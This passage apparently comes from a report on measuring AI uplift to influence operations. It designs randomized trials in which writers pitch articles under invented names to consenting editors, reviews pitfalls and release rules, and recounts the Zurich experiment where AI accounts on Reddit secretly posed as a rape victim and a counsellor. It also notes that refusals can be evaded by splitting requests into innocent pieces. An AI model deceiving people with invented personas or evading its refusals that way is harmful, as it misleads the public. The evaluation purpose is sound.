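| Labour | Willingness to do the work | Willingness to write a post | How much of a campaign the model can run alone | Not measured |
| Language skill | Not measured | English only, fluency not scored | Culturally tailored messages, but no native readers | Not measured |
| Placement | Willingness to package false claims to go viral | Not measured | Simulated accounts, bans and rate limits | Simulated feeds and followers |
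| Credibility | Willingness to help clone voices or invent supporters | Not measured | Claude plays the audience | Trust in a source is a number in a formula |
| Persuasion | Willingness to target voters by psychology | Not measured | Claude plays the audience | A formula changes opinions |
| Secrecy | Not measured | Not measured | Carrying on after simulated bans | Not measured |
| Feedback | Not measured | Not measured | Simulated replies and engagement figures | The manager sees simulated opinions |

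## How to design a test around the constraints that remain

A test of uplift gives two teams the same job and lets only one of them use the model. Researchers already run such trials in biology, cybersecurity and software engineering. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run them. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants. An evaluator can use the same method for influence operations by choosing a part of the work small enough to measure.

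A test should start small, as the Carnegie Endowment's work on measurement makes clear. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports about the technology's harms to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, all through one-off laboratory experiments. A workshop then settled on four questions for anyone planning a measurement. How will you detect AI-generated content? What is the baseline? Is the system controlled, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy? What else could have caused the change?

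An editor's inbox is a much better test setting than a national election, which does badly on all four criteria. With the inbox, the evaluator knows which pitches came from the team with the model, the team without it supplies the baseline, a few people make all the decisions, and random assignment rules out most other causes.

### Choosing the actor and the comparison

The evaluator first has to name the actor, because different actors face different constraints. A large intelligence service already has writers, linguists and forgers, so a test of what it would gain from AI should concentrate on editors, experts and exposure. A poor state may have nobody who writes good Tolmarkian, so its test should include labour and language skill. A contractor can usually produce plenty of text but has trouble finding readers for it.

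The large service is the best choice for studying the worst case, and a model is most likely to make a visible difference for the poor state. If there is money for only one test, the contractor has a practical advantage. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers can't recruit malicious actors and have to use stand-ins with different motives. Public-relations staff would be fairly realistic stand-ins for a contractor because their daily work is similar.

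The stand-ins should practise with the model before the test, because real operators will. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use AI.

The comparison team needs the best tools its sponsor could get without the new model, including translation software and the strongest downloadable model. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs to know what it adds to everything already available. Giving the comparison team only a search engine is simpler, and it suits a government that wants to know how much AI adds overall.

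Both teams should have the same hours, budget and instructions, and the evaluator should keep the same version of every model throughout the test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a new model came out halfway through data collection and the researchers let participants use it. Only 11% did, and it made no significant difference to the results, but a new model could affect the results of another trial.

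### One measurement for each constraint

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) offers a precedent for deciding which stages to test. The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and used incident records and experts' cost estimates to find the stages that were hardest for attackers. An evaluator could do the same for influence operations with platforms' takedown data and AI companies' threat reports.

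One of the team's criteria favoured attacks in which AI seemed likely to help. For influence operations, that would steer the test towards writing, where models help most but large services least need the help. The evaluator should instead choose the stages that held operations back, even if a model seems unlikely to help with them.

| Constraint | What to measure | What not to use instead |
|---|---|---|
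| Labour | Staff hours per usable item | Number of items |
| Language skill | How often native speakers pick out the foreign text | A grammar score |
| Placement | Share of pitches that editors or other gatekeepers accept | Number of accounts opened |
| Credibility | Share of items that survive an expert's check | Another model's opinion of them |
| Persuasion | Change in opinion per person reached | Likes |
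| Secrecy | Time until investigators expose the operation | Whether software flags the text as AI-written |
| Feedback | How often the team can tell which of two messages worked better | Number of figures on a dashboard |

Native speakers need to judge genuine local posts as well as the teams' posts. If they call 40% of a team's posts foreign but also 35% of the genuine ones, they have hardly detected anything. The judges should come from the community the operation is meant to infiltrate. A civil servant in Tolmark's capital might miss a mistake that any fisherman would notice.

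An expert checking a document should be able to phone its supposed author, played by a researcher, because a call is the simplest way to expose a borrowed name. To measure secrecy, the evaluator should report the share of operations still hidden after 30 days, since an average time until exposure can't be calculated when some operations are still hidden at the end of the study. Investigators could also do the exercise twice, with and without the model provider's logs, to find out how much risk an operator takes by using a hosted model.

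### A worked example with invented numbers

An evaluator recruits 50 public-relations writers and randomly gives half of them the new model. The others get the best tools available without it. All 50 play the role of Varnia's contractor, and each writes 15 pitches, under invented names, for articles opposing the air base. Editors who have agreed to take part judge these pitches mixed in with ones from real freelancers, without knowing which are which. Nothing they accept is published. The editors accept 2% of the pitches written without the new model and 6% of those written with it.

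To work out how many pitches each group needs, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two acceptance rates. The number is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.02 and 0.06, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 375 pitches per group, which 25 writers would produce at 15 pitches each. Editors would accept about 8 pitches from one group and 23 from the other, so the result would depend on roughly 30 acceptances.

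This calculation treats every pitch as independent, but pitches by the same writer will tend to get similar results. With *m* pitches per writer and a correlation of *r* between their results, the sample has to be 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large. For 15 pitches and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.7, so each group needs about 43 writers instead of 25.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter limit on false alarms, 0.5% instead of 5%, for new claims about AI's effects. That would take about 635 independent pitches per group. The stricter limit makes sense for a young field, but safety evaluators should worry at least as much about missing a real gain. At 80% power, a test misses a real threefold gain one time in five. Keeping the 5% limit and raising the power to 95% would take about 620 pitches. The evaluator can therefore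 protect against either mistake for almost the same money. Missing a real gain is the worse mistake if the company plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't take them back.

The comparison also affects how large the trial must be. If a downloadable model already gets 5% of pitches accepted and the new one gets 6%, detecting the difference takes more than 8,000 pitches per group. Evaluators are unlikely to find editors willing to read that many, so a realistic study could only rule out a large gain.

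A threefold gain in acceptance can matter more than a hundredfold gain in output when editors read only a limited number of pitches. Suppose that Varnia's contractor can write 50 pitches a month with its present tools and 5,000 with the new model, but Tolmark's editors will read only 100 a month from writers they don't know. The new model's extra output would then only double the number of pitches read.

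| What the model improves | Pitches read | Share accepted | Articles a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Writing speed | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Acceptance | 50 | 6% | 3 |
| Both | 100 | 6% | 6 |

Writing a hundred times faster doubles the number of articles, while tripling the acceptance rate triples it. Writing speed would matter more if editors read everything, because 5,000 pitches at a 2% acceptance rate would produce 100 articles. The evaluator therefore has to ask editors how many pitches from strangers they read, as well as measure how many they accept.

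### From stage results to a decision

When one stage feeds the next, the evaluator can multiply their results. If each article has 10,000 readers and changes the minds of one in 200, one article a month changes 50 minds and six change 300.

But editors may prefer cautious articles that persuade hardly anyone. If the accepted articles written with the model persuade only half as well, the total is 150. So the evaluator should show readers the articles that editors accepted instead of a fresh sample. Testing a whole campaign at once would capture such links between stages, but each campaign would be expensive and yield only one result, and the evaluator might not be able to tell which stage caused a failure.

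Rodriguez and colleagues propose combining the cost savings at different stages into one score, which is convenient for comparing models. For influence operations, though, a large saving on writing could hide the fact that editors accept no more pitches than before, so a report should also show each stage separately.

The evaluator and the company should agree on the consequences before anyone sees the data. A rule for the example might look like this:

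| Result against the best tools available without the model | Response |
|---|---|
| Only staff hours fall | Release with ordinary monitoring for networks of fake accounts |
| Acceptance at least doubles | Warn editors before release, and check the identity of customers who draft pitches in bulk under several names |
| Acceptance at least doubles, and the articles also survive expert checks and stay hidden as long as before | Limit access to vetted customers until a new test shows that safeguards remove most of the gain |
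| A downloadable model does equally well | Release, and help editors verify new contributors |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Withholding a model achieves little if Varnia can download an equally good one, so the last response is less lax than it may look.

A rule also has to allow for uncertainty. With 375 independent pitches per group and acceptance rates of 2% and 6%, the true rate in the second group could plausibly be 1.3 to 6.8 times the rate in the first. The trial shows that acceptance rose, but not that it doubled. The best estimate is good enough for an easy, reversible step such as warning editors, but a company might reasonably want a larger trial before it restricts a product for everyone.

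*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because nobody currently uses such studies for a go/no-go decision, and that researchers should instead describe how AI changes people's work. But a decision to release a model is close enough to go/no-go that the company needs a number. The description is still useful, because if the writers' logs show that better English explains the whole gain, an ordinary translation tool might supply most of it, and restricting the model would do little good.

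### How such tests mislead

The most common mistake is to count output as impact. A test makes this mistake if a team could raise its score by posting everything twice. Lai and colleagues describe the relationship between how much content an operation produces and how many people it reaches as "complex and nonlinear", so output can't be used as a measure of reach.

Treating refusal as inability makes a model look safer than it is. Failures suggest refusal when they cluster at the start of a task and disappear once someone breaks the request into innocent-looking pieces. The evaluator should record refusals separately from poor work and repeat the test on a helpful-only version of the model. Refusal rates can also change during a trial. One expert told Paskov's team that a model had begun refusing more often after an update, even though its name hadn't changed.

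A test exaggerates the gain if the comparison team's tools are outdated. Readers need a dated list of those tools to check for this, and the evaluator should rerun the comparison team's part of the test when a better downloadable model appears.

The comparison team can also have too much help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now contain AI and that participants can easily use commercial models after hours. If a quarter of the comparison team's pitches in the worked example secretly came from the new model, its acceptance rate would rise from 2% to 3%. Detecting the remaining difference would take about 745 pitches per group, twice as many as before. Practitioners suggest lending participants restricted laptops and letting them admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

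Forced attention is harder to correct for. One sign of it is that nearly everyone finishes the conversation because the researchers are paying them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shows that scaling such a study's effect by the share of people who would see the message in ordinary life can still be badly wrong. The secretly altered chatbot raised its assigned subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. Being assigned to that chatbot raised the share of people who received its argument by 51 percentage points. Multiplying that increase by the effect of a single open conversation, 0.36 standard deviations, predicts a shift of about 0.18, but the actual shift was 0.034. The message was rarer, and it was also much weaker because it was a passing remark in a conversation about something else.

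If a test uses a model in place of real readers, its result may depend on the simulation. It does if the result changes a great deal when a different model plays the readers. Even a few hundred real people judging some of the same posts would show whether the simulated readers are too easily convinced.

Small trials can falsely reassure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, including one run by Anthropic in 2025 that found "no evidence of uplift" with eight participants. A trial that size could miss a large effect. Even a large trial covers only the route it tests. A model that doesn't help an operator get past editors might still help the operator impersonate an activist on Telegram.

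### Why not test on an unsuspecting public?

A closed study loses some realism, because editors who know about it may be more suspicious than usual, or less careful because nothing will go to print. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not telling their subjects about the study.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta". A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. For some of the comments, the researchers used another model to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, in order to tailor the reply.

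*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of them. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

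The researchers defended the secrecy, saying that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Their defence is partly convincing, because realistic evidence on AI persuasion was scarce and hostile states run influence operations without asking for consent.

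How the researchers ran the study weakens it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The researchers also falsely claimed in the profiling model's instructions that the users had given informed consent.

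Zurich formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist quoted in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says researchers have to inform participants of even low risks. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to harm beyond the individuals, asking whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

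The secrecy also produced less knowledge than one might expect. In the draft results, personalised replies had the highest success rate, 18%, according to The Decoder. But the people who judged them had come to the forum asking for arguments against their own views, so this is weak evidence about readers who don't want their views challenged. The public archive also doesn't record which model or method produced each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not compare the models or methods.

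Researchers can keep much of the realism and still ask for consent. Participants in the eight-week chatbot experiment knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but they used the chatbot for their own purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent in their 2026 debating experiments without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) hid the chatbot's motive, obtained an ethics board's approval for the deception, kept to mild subjects and explained everything at the end. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) exposed some groups to possibly false claims, and everyone in those groups went through a corrective briefing before leaving.

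Testing inside an online community also requires the moderators' permission. The r/ChangeMyView moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, but would have refused the Zurich experiment. An evaluator who is refused has to look for another community or build a closed one. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert and two colleagues likewise condemned the Zurich study while arguing for open, ethical experiments.

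Editors' consent is not enough to justify a live test of placement, because editors who agree to be deceived can't agree on behalf of their readers. The articles in the worked example are therefore not published. To make the editors' choices more realistic, the evaluator could give each editor a limited budget for buying articles and deduct money for every invented author they accept.

### Checking predictions after release

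Before release, the evaluator should write down what the test predicts, with a date and a number. Goldstein and colleagues did part of this in their 2023 forecast, and threat reports have since given examples of several changes they predicted. But the predictions had no numbers, so nobody can say whether the changes were larger or smaller than the researchers expected.

The worked example gives a more exact prediction, that editors will accept about 6% of pitches written with the model. AI companies could help check this by reporting how many pitches an operation drafted and how many articles it placed. Dividing articles placed by pitches drafted would give a rough acceptance rate, probably a little too low because operators don't send every draft. One such rate would not prove that the model caused the gain, but a rate far from 6% would show that the closed study was wrong about real editors.

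Threat reports can disprove a reassuring test result more easily than they can confirm one. If testers conclude that a model can't keep an invented expert convincing for a month, one well-documented case of a model doing so is enough to prove them wrong. A year without such a case is much weaker evidence that they are right, because threat reports cover only the operations that a company caught.

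Trends are harder to check than single claims. Lai and colleagues found that most research on influence operations consists of unsystematic case studies, so there is no good baseline from before generative AI. A company can still use its own records to compare one model with the next, provided it also reports how much effort it put into finding operations.
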